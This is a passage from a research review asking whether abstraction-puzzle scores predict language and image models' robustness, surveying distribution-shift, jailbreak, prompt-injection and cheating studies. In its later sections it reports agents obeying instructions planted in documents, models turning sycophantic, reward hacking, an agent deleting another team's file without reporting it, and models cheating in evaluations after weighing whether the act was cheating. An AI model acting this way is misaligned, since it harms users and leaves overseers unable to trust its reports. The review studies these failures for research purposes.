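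Controlling for general capability can also cause an error in the other direction, by hiding a real effect of abstraction. If the capability score includes the puzzles, as Epoch AI's index does, holding it constant removes part of what the puzzles measure. The same happens if skill at finding rules helps cause general capability, as defenders of the tests might argue. A model that is better at finding rules may learn more from its training and so improve at everything, including unfamiliar inputs. Even then, the partial correlation would show whether someone who knows a model's general score can forecast better by adding its puzzle score.

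Even if the partial correlation were near zero, a puzzle score could still be useful for a new model with few published results. It could stand in for the general capability score and give a rough forecast of robustness, but only if the developer has not trained specifically for the puzzles.

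## Do abstraction and human-like concepts go with robustness outside puzzles?

To judge whether a model's puzzle score improves a forecast of its robustness, researchers need to know how robust models of the same general ability normally are. For image classifiers, they can read this off a graph.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 image models, testing each on two sets of pictures. The familiar set came from the same source as the model's training pictures. The shifted set came from elsewhere, such as wildlife cameras in new places. When they plotted accuracy on one set against accuracy on the other, the models fell almost on a straight line. (They first stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move.)

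| Familiar pictures | Shifted pictures | Models | Variation the line accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten categories | A new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 99.7% |
| ImageNet, photos in 1,000 categories | A new collection made in the same way | 219 | 99.6% |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 98.4% |
| Wildlife photos, models first trained on ImageNet | Photos from other cameras | 66 | 88.1% |
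| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from other cameras | 63 | 53.6% |

Changing a model's size, training time or number of training pictures moved it along the line but not off it. Even old methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as modern networks.

The line makes it possible to separate robustness from accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two models. Model A gets 80% of familiar pictures right and 75% of shifted ones, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both sets, but A loses less. Effective robustness is a model's distance above or below the line:

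effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on familiar data)

β is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. If the line predicted 70% for A and 78% for B, A's effective robustness would be +5 points and B's would be −2.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques meant to increase robustness helped little or not at all with natural changes in photos. Resistance to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, was at most a weak predictor of resistance to natural ones. The same may be true of language models, so a model that can handle puzzles with a shuffled alphabet may still fail to handle the changes it meets in use.

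Only more varied training data helped against several natural shifts, and it did not always help. Three of the best models trained on much larger collections were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line, but another, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below it. OpenAI's CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, later did much better. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out the number of images as the reason for this improvement, because training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy without moving a model off the line.

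An abstraction score would have to predict effective robustness to add anything to a general score. That means it would have to correlate with accuracy under shift when familiar accuracy is held constant, as in a partial correlation. On the new ImageNet collection, the line leaves only 0.4% of the variation unexplained, so no other test could add much. An abstraction score could add more where models are scattered widely around the line.

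### Where the line breaks down

One such case is detecting tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differ. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. Results also followed the line less closely under some artificial changes, especially a common kind of random noise.

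Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where the relationship reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that errors in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. Shortcuts can also cause it, because a model that relies on them more does better on familiar data but worse on data where they no longer work.

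A straight-line trend between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can also hide groups of examples where the trend reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups on which the models with the best accuracy on familiar data did worst. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. For example, Jarvis (2026) reports in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall were worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. A model might learn to associate a disease with a mark that one hospital puts on its X-rays, then miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the mark.

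The search was designed to find failures, so it shows that they exist but not how often a hospital would encounter them. But *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks with a neat line leave out the shifts that make shortcuts harmful. If so, the near-perfect lines partly reflect the choice of benchmarks, and a test of whether a model uses the intended rule would be most useful for the shifts these benchmarks omit.

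### Language models on and off the line

Language models follow similar trends. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) measured loss, the size of a model's errors in predicting text, in more than 6,000 saved copies of models at different stages of training. A model's loss on one dataset predicted its loss on another along a smooth curve. The training data largely determined the curve. Changing the model's size or replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different type of network, had almost no effect on it.

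Models from different companies learn from different text, so they may lie on different curves, and two models with the same general score could differ in robustness. It is also hard to tell which data are familiar to each model. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this problem for image models by plotting their accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on two familiar test sets, one for each source of training images. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial language model whose training data are secret.

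Robustness to one shift may also be a poor predictor of robustness to another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven shifted datasets throughout the tuning. From each score, they subtracted the accuracy predicted by performance on familiar data. The remainders rose and fell together for some pairs of datasets and moved in opposite directions for others, and the same pair could do either depending on the model. One model with 30 billion parameters got 86.0% right on one shifted dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

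These datasets all test much the same skill, so a model's score on one should be easier to predict from its score on another than from its score on grid puzzles. However, the study tracked individual models during tuning instead of comparing finished models, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. It therefore shows that a single shifted test is a weak basis for a forecast, but not how well test scores would rank today's leading models.

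### Maths problems with new names and numbers

The best-known test of language models under surface shift uses school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from the popular benchmark GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. A problem about Ana buying 3 tickets at 12 euros each might become one about Omar buying 4 at 15 euros.

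Of 25 models, 21 did unusually well on the original questions compared with the new versions, which suggests that some of the originals were in their training data. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did, though the loss was already negligible for GPT-4o. Adding a sentence that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, such as the colour of the tickets, lowered accuracy far more, by as much as 65%.

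Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasised how much scores varied between versions, with one model's best and worst scores more than 12 points apart. But a model with an independent 80% chance of getting each question right would typically show a gap of about 18 points across 50 versions. The spread is therefore evidence that the model answered inconsistently, but not that it found some versions harder than others.

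Newer models have largely overcome the problem of new names and numbers. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, lost only 1.3 points when it reasoned in words. Running code did not make it more robust, although code had helped GPT-4 with shuffled alphabets. Irrelevant details may be harder to overcome. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which OpenAI's o3 tried to use an irrelevant number, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

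*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised harder competition problems in 13 ways. For example, it inserted "not not" before numbers and adjectives, or wrote every second line backwards. Each prompt explained how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy, while open models lost up to 54% on average. Claude 4.6 Opus also did badly, largely because it refused to answer many of the disguised prompts.

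These failures have different causes. A model that refuses may still be able to find the rule, so a test of rule-finding would not predict refusals. Some of the open models' failures came from the length of their reasoning. When Golikov and colleagues gave them several ordinary problems in a row, accuracy on the last one fell.

### Training a model to abstract

Correlations between models can't establish whether abstraction causes robustness. An experiment that makes models abstract more can. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, trained small open models to restate arithmetic problems in symbols before solving them. The ticket problem would go through four steps:

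1. Replace the numbers with symbols, so that 12 becomes *in0* and 3 becomes *in1*.
2. Reason in symbols and write *out0 = in0 × in1*.
3. Extract the equation from the reasoning.
4. Put the numbers back and calculate 36.

The models first learned from worked examples. They then practised by trial and error, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for equations close to the reference solution:

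reward = maximum × (1 − edits needed / length of the longer solution)

An edit adds, removes or replaces one symbol. This reward gives a model partial credit for a nearly correct abstraction.

The table compares this method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with trial-and-error training on the same problems without symbols. The first two columns of scores use 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, and the last two use the full set of 1,319.

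| Model and method | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Original 1,319 | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, ordinary reasoning | 38.0% | 34.0% | 42.4% | 22.7% |
| 0.5 billion, trained without symbols | 35.0% | 32.3% | 38.0% | 15.2% |
| 0.5 billion, AbstRaL | 44.0% | 44.6% | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, ordinary reasoning | 95.0% | 87.7% | 91.8% | 76.3% |
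| 7 billion, trained without symbols | 96.0% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| 7 billion, AbstRaL | 91.0% | 90.2% | 89.2% | 82.3% |

AbstRaL almost eliminated the drop in accuracy caused by new names and numbers. But the larger model also became less accurate on the original problems, perhaps partly because it relied less on remembered questions. Training that model without symbols left its drop about as large as before, so extra practice alone can't explain the improvement. The equation solver can't explain it either, because both models did nearly as well when they carried out every step themselves.

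When problems contained irrelevant details, however, training the larger model without symbols helped almost as much as AbstRaL did. AbstRaL also teaches models to list the smaller questions they need to answer and to quote the relevant facts at each step. When Gao and colleagues removed this planning but kept the symbols, the larger model's score with irrelevant details fell from 82.3% to 66.8%, while its score with new numbers hardly changed. It seems that symbols help models handle new numbers and planning helps them ignore irrelevant details.

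The effect on other tasks was mostly small. For the larger model, 14 of 18 scores changed by less than a point. The main exception was BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, where its score rose from 43.7% to 54.8%.

This is good evidence that one kind of abstraction can make a model robust to one kind of surface shift. But Gao and colleagues did not measure how well the models solve abstraction puzzles. A model might be good at grid puzzles and still not treat the numbers in a word problem as variables, unless its training taught it to.

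### The same procedure in words, graphs and code

AbstRaL's models learned and applied their method on similar arithmetic problems. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a procedure carries over when a problem looks completely different. The main task was to find the shortest time needed to finish a job with several steps, some of which can happen at the same time.

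Suppose making tea involves boiling water for 5 minutes, warming the pot for 2 and then brewing for 3. The water and the pot can heat at the same time, so the tea takes at least 5 + 3 = 8 minutes. In general, the minimum time is the duration of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Lin and colleagues wrote such problems in ordinary language, as graphs of linked steps, and as computer code, and the same procedure solves all three versions.

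They trained small open models on one form and tested them on all three. Training on graphs or code often gave high scores on that form but did not reliably help with word problems. After training on graphs alone, one model added up all the times in word problems, which would give 10 minutes for the tea.

Training on graphs first and then on words worked much better. The table shows results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and for GPT-4o without extra training. The last column shows results on the same problems in African American Vernacular English, which the extra training did not include.

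| Training | Standard English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs, then words | 78.2% | 57.3% |
| Words only, for the same number of steps | 69.8% | 50.7% |
| Words, then graphs | 43.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 78.2% | 72.4% |

The small model seems to have learned something from the graphs that it could use once it had also practised with words. But training on code first did not work for planning problems, so practice with symbols is not helpful in itself. The small model also tied with GPT-4o in standard English but scored 15 points below it in the dialect, a difference that their standard English scores would not have predicted.

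Lin and colleagues then examined which problems the small model solved, using a formula based on Gentner's structure mapping to measure how similar each test problem was in structure to the problems the model had learned. Success correlated slightly better with having learned a few very similar problems than with having learned many moderately similar ones. They interpret this result as analogy. The result also resembles Medin and Schaffer's theory of stored examples, except that here the similarity is in structure.

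The evidence for either interpretation is weak. The two correlations for word problems after training on graphs and then words were 0.265 and 0.245, and each was the highest of several that Lin and colleagues tried. The higher one accounts for only about 7% of the variation in success.

### Human-like concepts in vision

Researchers can directly measure how human-like an image model's concepts are. They ask people which of two pictures is more like a third, then check whether the model's internal representations yield the same answer. The share of matching answers is the model's representational alignment with people. This alignment concerns how the model organises images, not whether it shares human goals.

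Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, used information theory to predict how alignment affects learning from a few examples. They treat learning as a conversation in which a teacher describes a new object through such comparisons. If teacher and student disagree on a share ε of comparisons, each answer carries this much usable information, in bits:

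C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of comparisons the student needs is proportional to 1/C. With 10% disagreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many as with perfect agreement, and with 30%, about 8 times as many. At 50%, the answers are useless because they match the student's own view no more often than a coin toss would. At 90%, they are as useful as at 10%, because a student who knows the disagreement rate can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U shape, with both very high and very low alignment helping.

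Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image models, using more than 425,000 judgments from 1,200 people. Models with high or low alignment learned better from a few examples than models in the middle. The pattern was similar for accuracy on shifted pictures:

| Five models with | Photos that fool most models | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Black-and-white sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
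| Highest alignment | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Alignment nearest the average | 10% | 39% | 27% |
| Lowest alignment | 31% | 51% | 38% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect of alignment, because the groups are tiny and may also differ in ordinary accuracy. A model's distance from average alignment correlated at only 0.17 to 0.24 with its accuracy on the three sets when ordinary ImageNet accuracy was held constant, which accounts for about 3% to 6% of the variation. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example.

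The results also match the theory less closely than they seem to. In the theory, the bottom of the U is at 50% agreement with people, but in the analysis it is at the average alignment of the 491 models. Under the theory, low alignment helps only models that disagree with people more often than chance, and a model can be far below the average without doing that.

The correlation with learning from a few examples was strongest for pictures of everyday objects, like those used to measure alignment. It was weaker for greyscale images of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits. Human-like concepts of animals and furniture therefore seem to help mostly with learning about similar things.

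Experiments that train models to match human similarity judgments give better evidence about cause. In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found that doing this naively could damage what a model had already learned about fine differences between pictures. A method that changed only the broad organisation of the model's concepts improved learning from a few examples. In 2025, Muttenthaler and another team trained one model to imitate human judgments and used it to adjust several others. The adjusted models matched human judgments better and were more accurate under distribution shift. Human-like organisation can therefore make vision models more robust, though these judgments concern what pictures show, not the abstract rules that puzzles test.

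### Shape, texture and averages

Human-like concepts predict robustness to adversarial shifts less well. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 image models on 106 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a model's activity with recordings from primate brains, others compare its behaviour with people's, and the rest are engineering tests, such as recognising objects in low-contrast pictures. The study then made tiny changes to the pixels, chosen to cause errors, and recorded how often each model still gave the right answer.

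The average brain score accounted for at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack, the average behaviour score for 7.1%, and the average engineering score for 27%. Individual benchmarks varied widely, and some behaviour scores correlated negatively with accuracy under the stronger attacks. The best predictors were mostly tests involving texture or shape.

Several of these tests use pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Hoak and colleagues describe the tests in their conclusion as measuring a preference for texture over shape, but a model scores higher if it answers "cat", so the positive correlation is with reliance on shape. Other strong predictors compared models with the brain's early responses to textures.

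With 106 benchmarks, a few would correlate with robustness by chance. Chance is less likely to explain correlations with so many related benchmarks, though some of them are different scores from the same pictures. Hoak and colleagues also did not control for ordinary accuracy, which may have inflated the correlations.

A plausible reason for the link is that texture depends on fine detail, which tiny changes to pixels can disturb, while an outline is harder to disrupt without anyone noticing. A shape test therefore measures whether a model depends on the information that the attack changes. Hoak and colleagues cite Ajay Subramanian and colleagues, who found that the level of detail a network relies on helps explain both its preference for shape and its resistance to attack.

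Averaging test scores can hide such a link even when one of the tests predicts robustness well. Suppose that one of 25 unrelated tests correlates at 0.6 with robustness and the rest do not correlate with it. The correlation between the average and robustness is then 0.6 / √25 = 0.12. If another test correlates at −0.6, the two cancel out and the average has no correlation with robustness.

A score on grid puzzles also averages performance across rules about symmetry, counting, movement and much else. Some of these skills may matter for a particular shift, but most don't. A narrower test can predict better, but choosing one requires knowing which information the shift will disturb. Researchers can work that out in advance for a pixel attack, but a company usually can't know what its customers will ask next year.

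## Do the scores predict resistance to manipulation and faithfulness to the intended goal?

Unlike a customer, an attacker sets out to make a model fail and can keep trying new inputs until one works. The usual outcome measure for an adversarial shift is the attack success rate, the share of manipulation attempts that succeed. A model can also go wrong without an attacker, by pursuing a goal its user or developer didn't intend.

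### Understanding a request and knowing whom to obey

Puzzle scores could plausibly predict resistance to manipulation. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly using plainly worded examples. When someone disguises such a request, the wording is new but the right response is still to refuse, just as the rule in a letter-string problem stays the same when the alphabet changes. A model that represents what a request is about separately from its wording should refuse both versions.

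*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) lists several arguments of this kind, including the claim that a truly superintelligent system would not fall for trivial tricks. It also lists replies, such as that people are intelligent and still see optical illusions, and that attackers get better as models do. The paper calls the arguments on both sides dubious because each sounds convincing until someone checks it against data.

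A more basic objection is that many attacks succeed because the model understands them. An assistant that obeys the white text in an email and forwards the whole inbox has read the instruction correctly and carried it out competently. Its mistake was to treat a stranger's text as the user's. Skill at finding rules in grids doesn't determine whose instructions a model should follow or which requests it should refuse. Developers decide both and train the model accordingly, so two equally able models can behave very differently. A model that understands a disguised harmful request is also better placed to recognise the harm, but better able to fulfil the request.

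If understanding matters most, attacks should succeed less often against more capable models, whoever developed them. If training matters most, attack success rates should differ widely between developers, even for models of similar ability.

### Tricky questions and jailbreaks

Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a general gain in capability as progress in safety. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks measure anything else, and checked in three steps:

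1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and extracted a general capability factor, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation.
2. They scored the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

The measure of capability for image models was ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The results on manipulation fell into two groups. A jailbreak here is an attempt to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse.

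| Test | Correlation between capability and robustness |
|---|---|
| ANLI, questions written to fool earlier language models | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE, language questions with misleading changes | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++, a harder version | 0.458 |
| ImageNet-A, photos that fool most image models | 0.979 |
| Three collections of jailbreaks | −0.284, −0.314 and −0.428 |
| Tiny changes to pixels, chosen to cause errors | −0.418 |

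The positive correlations don't by themselves show that more capable models are harder to trick. Models' scores on the ordinary questions behind AdvGLUE correlated with capability at 0.617, about as strongly as their scores on the altered versions. The altered questions therefore seem to measure mainly whether a model is good at that kind of question. Showing greater resistance to trickery would require a measure like effective robustness, which adjusts for accuracy on ordinary questions.

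Ren and colleagues suggest that the split is between fixed tests and attacks that adapt to the model. This fits the image results, because ImageNet-A is a fixed set of photos and the pixel changes are tailored to the model. It fits the language results less well, since the jailbreaks also came from ready-made collections. The difference between the tasks may explain those results better. ANLI questions have a right answer, which a more capable model is more likely to find, but resisting a jailbreak requires the model to decline to answer.

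The negative correlations for jailbreaks are also weak evidence that greater capability makes models less resistant to them. With 26 models, the 95% interval for the median correlation runs from about −0.63 to 0.08. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since put much more work into resisting jailbreaks. The finding that has held up best is that the sign of the correlation depended on the kind of manipulation, so capability could not predict robustness as a single property.

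### Resistance through incomprehension

A model can also resist an attack because it fails to understand what the attacker wants. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with at most five billion parameters against 12 kinds of attempt to get harmful answers, including plain harmful questions. The very small MobiLlama 0.5B gave harmful answers to 53% of the plain questions but to only 1% under one of the most elaborate attacks. Its replies to elaborate attacks often had little to do with the request, yet a table of attack success rates would make it look well defended against that attack.

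Across all 59 models, size had almost no correlation with the average attack success rate (0.11, which could easily be chance). Two attacks that depend on the model following the meaning of a text succeeded more often on larger models, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50. Size is a poor measure of ability, but Wang and colleagues note that the larger models were also better at reasoning and following instructions, and think this made them easier to manipulate. So among weak models, better understanding may at first raise the attack success rate. Whether it later lowers the rate depends on what else the model has learned.

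Some of these models come in pairs that share most of their training, which makes the comparison cleaner. MiniCPM-2B has one version trained on example answers and another trained further on which of two answers people prefer. The average attack success rate was 42% for the first version and 61% for the second, so one extra stage of training can change resistance by almost 20 points in an otherwise similar model. Wang and colleagues found that the version with preference training was easier to attack in most such pairs.

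### Persuasion and misleading context

One of the 12 attacks relies on persuasion. It succeeded between 15% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models in a family reason better, but that did not predict whether the attack would succeed more or less often against them. In the SmolLM family, the success rate rose with size, from 26% to 41% to 50%. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 44% in the smallest model to 31% at four billion parameters, and was 34% at 14 billion.

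A user can unintentionally mislead a model by stating an opinion. Sycophancy is the tendency to repeat the answer the user seems to prefer. In Ren and colleagues' data, capability correlated at −0.668 with resistance to sycophancy, so the more capable chat models of 2024 tended to be more sycophantic. The 95% interval runs from about −0.84 to −0.38, which makes this result firmer than those for jailbreaks. The correlation was nearly the same (−0.656) in models without chat training.

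It also fits the objection about obedience. To tell users what they want to hear, a model has to work out what that is, and a more capable model is better at inferring it from a few hints. The inference may be sound even though the model misuses it, and a puzzle with one right answer doesn't test how a model uses what it infers.

### Instructions hidden in documents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, and it reads a lot of material that its user did not write. Two 2026 studies measured how often agents obey instructions an attacker planted in such material.

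*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 indirect prompt injections against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and against Gemini in all 37.

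The attack success rate correlated at −0.31 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were slightly more resistant on average, but with only 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often (8.5% against 4.8%). Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and how its developer trained it matter more than its capability.

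Within the Claude family, the more capable models did show more resistance. The rate was 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for the smaller Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku, the smallest. This may be because the same safety training works better on a more capable model, which would support the argument from understanding. But three models are a very small sample, and outsiders don't know whether Anthropic trained them all in the same way.

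The science scores came from outside sources and may also have been measured under a different setup from the one attacked, since most models in the competition ran without written reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues later replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models in the competition and two others. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the version of Kimi K2 that reasons in writing and 35% against the version that doesn't, so reasoning may help a little.

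Newer models still differ widely. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, keeps a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers another competition, from November 2026. Attack success rates for the 24 models in that competition ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 40 longer computing tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying a program, and planted instructions in the files and other material the models would encounter. The average attack success rate was 19.6%. Across the 16 models in that analysis, the correlation between attack success rate and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult exam, was −0.28. The interval, about −0.68 to 0.25, again includes zero.

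Nguyen and colleagues also ran nearly all the models on the same tasks without an attack, which gives a more relevant measure of ability than an exam does. Here are five of the models:

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% |

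The bottom three models did the work equally well, but attacks on one of them succeeded more than three times as often as on another. Across the 18 models with both figures, the correlation between the two is only about 0.07. GPT-5 was easier to manipulate than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. It often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out along with the user's request. It still completed the user's request in 94% of the attacked runs. The objection about obedience predicts this kind of failure, in which a model does good work for both the user and the attacker.

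The effect of a simple warning supports the same view. On a set of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, Nguyen and colleagues added explicit instructions not to follow commands found in outside material. The attacks' average success rate across five models fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The warning did not make the models better at reasoning, so they must already have been able to tell many of the planted instructions from the user's but had not acted on the difference.

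The attack success rate is an imperfect measure, which limits how well any score could predict it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in INFUSE, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short. Its rate was 11.4% on a separate automatic check for actual damage. The software around the model also affects the result, as it did for ARC-AGI-3. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, with the model, task and attack unchanged, only 22% succeeded again.

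### General capability as a stand-in

These correlations all use exams, model size or a general capability factor as a stand-in for an abstraction test. An abstraction score could in principle predict better. For example, a model that is good at telling which features of a situation matter might also be good at noticing that an instruction doesn't belong to the task.

The results still show how hard such an effect would be to find. Both 2026 studies of agents report correlations close to −0.3 between capability and attack success. If puzzle scores correlate with capability at 0.85, as assumed before, and have no further link with resistance, they would correlate with attack success at 0.85 × −0.3, or about −0.26. Researchers would need about 60 independent models to distinguish that from zero, and the two studies had 13 and 16. Studies of this size could detect a link only if puzzle scores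 predicted resistance considerably better than general capability does.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

A model can pursue the wrong goal even when nobody is trying to fool it. In CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels, the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on new levels with the coin somewhere else. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

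Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system's skills carry over to a new situation but the goal its developers intended does not. It has the same cause as a shortcut. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every training level, just as shape and position both sort the training pictures of stars and moons. We can tell the two goals apart only in a level with the coin in a new place. The remedy is also similar. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

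In grid puzzles, a solver with the wrong rule usually produces a wrong grid and loses points. The CoinRun agent, however, would do well on any test of running and jumping, and a more skilful agent with the same goal would be just as likely to miss the coin. A test of skill can't detect the problem unless it includes cases where the intended and learned goals lead to different actions.

Most abstraction tests can't show a difference between the intended goal and what is scored, because the only goal is to produce the right grid. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, since the solver has to find out what counts as winning, but in a game whatever the program rewards is the goal by definition. A user who asks for working software wants more than code that passes an automatic check of a few cases. Skill at discovering what earns points might help a model work out what the user wants, or it might help the model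 find cases the check misses.

In Ren and colleagues' 2024 data, more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but did not behave better. Capability correlated at 0.822 with scores on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations. It correlated at −0.499 with good behaviour on MACHIAVELLI, which uses text adventure games to measure how much harm a model does in pursuit of its aims. MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models, so the decline was small.

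### How often models cheat

A related problem in current agents is reward hacking, in which they satisfy an automatic check without doing the job. It differs from the CoinRun case because the user usually states the goal and sometimes the rules.

Gray Swan measures how often this happens on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store did so in a way the user hadn't intended, by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

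The table shows the share of runs in which each model cheated, as of early December 2026. The rates for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
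| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which again suggests that the developer matters. But the rates for Google's three models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing the developer is not enough to predict a model's rate either.

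Three of these models also have scores on ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.0% | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst on both, as expected if puzzle scores predict behavior. But three models are far too few to support a correlation, because two unrelated rankings of three models agree perfectly one time in six. The puzzle scores for Fable and Astra come from the standard harness, and ARC Prize doesn't name the harness for Flash. Astra scores higher than Fable in the adapted harness, so if Flash stayed last, the rank correlation between puzzle score and honest work would rise from 0.5 to 1 with no change to the models.

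By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had similar scores on the older puzzles, tying on ARC-AGI-1 and finishing less than seven points apart on ARC-AGI-2. A buyer could not have told from those scores that one model cheats in fewer than 1% of runs and the other in most of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear trend with capability and attributes much of the variation to how developers trained the models. However, five models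 may be too few to reveal a moderate trend, and AISI's automatic monitor probably missed some cases.

AISI also looked at whether the models knew they were cheating. In some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Better understanding would not have prevented that. In other cases, a model that had cheated described the action afterwards as allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules. A model better at inferring what a rule is for might make fewer of these mistakes. AISI does not say how many attempts fall into each group, so the share that better abstraction might prevent is unknown.

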